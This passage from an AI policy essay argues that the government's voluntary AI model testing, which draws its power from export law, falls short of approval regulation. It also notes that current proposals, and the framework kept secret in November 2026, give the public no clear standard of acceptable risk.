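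It still falls short of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because the testing isn't clearly linked to the power to stop a release. The testing is voluntary, and the power comes from export law, which Congress didn't write to test whether AI models are safe. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

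None of these proposals or policies gives the public a standard of acceptable risk. Hinton wants companies to prove that their models are safe, but hasn't said how safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute leaves thresholds for later, the AI Now Institute wants benefits to outweigh harms, and Salvador leaves the requirements to the regulator. The government's framework may contain a standard, but while it stays secret, developers can't prepare to meet it and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company.
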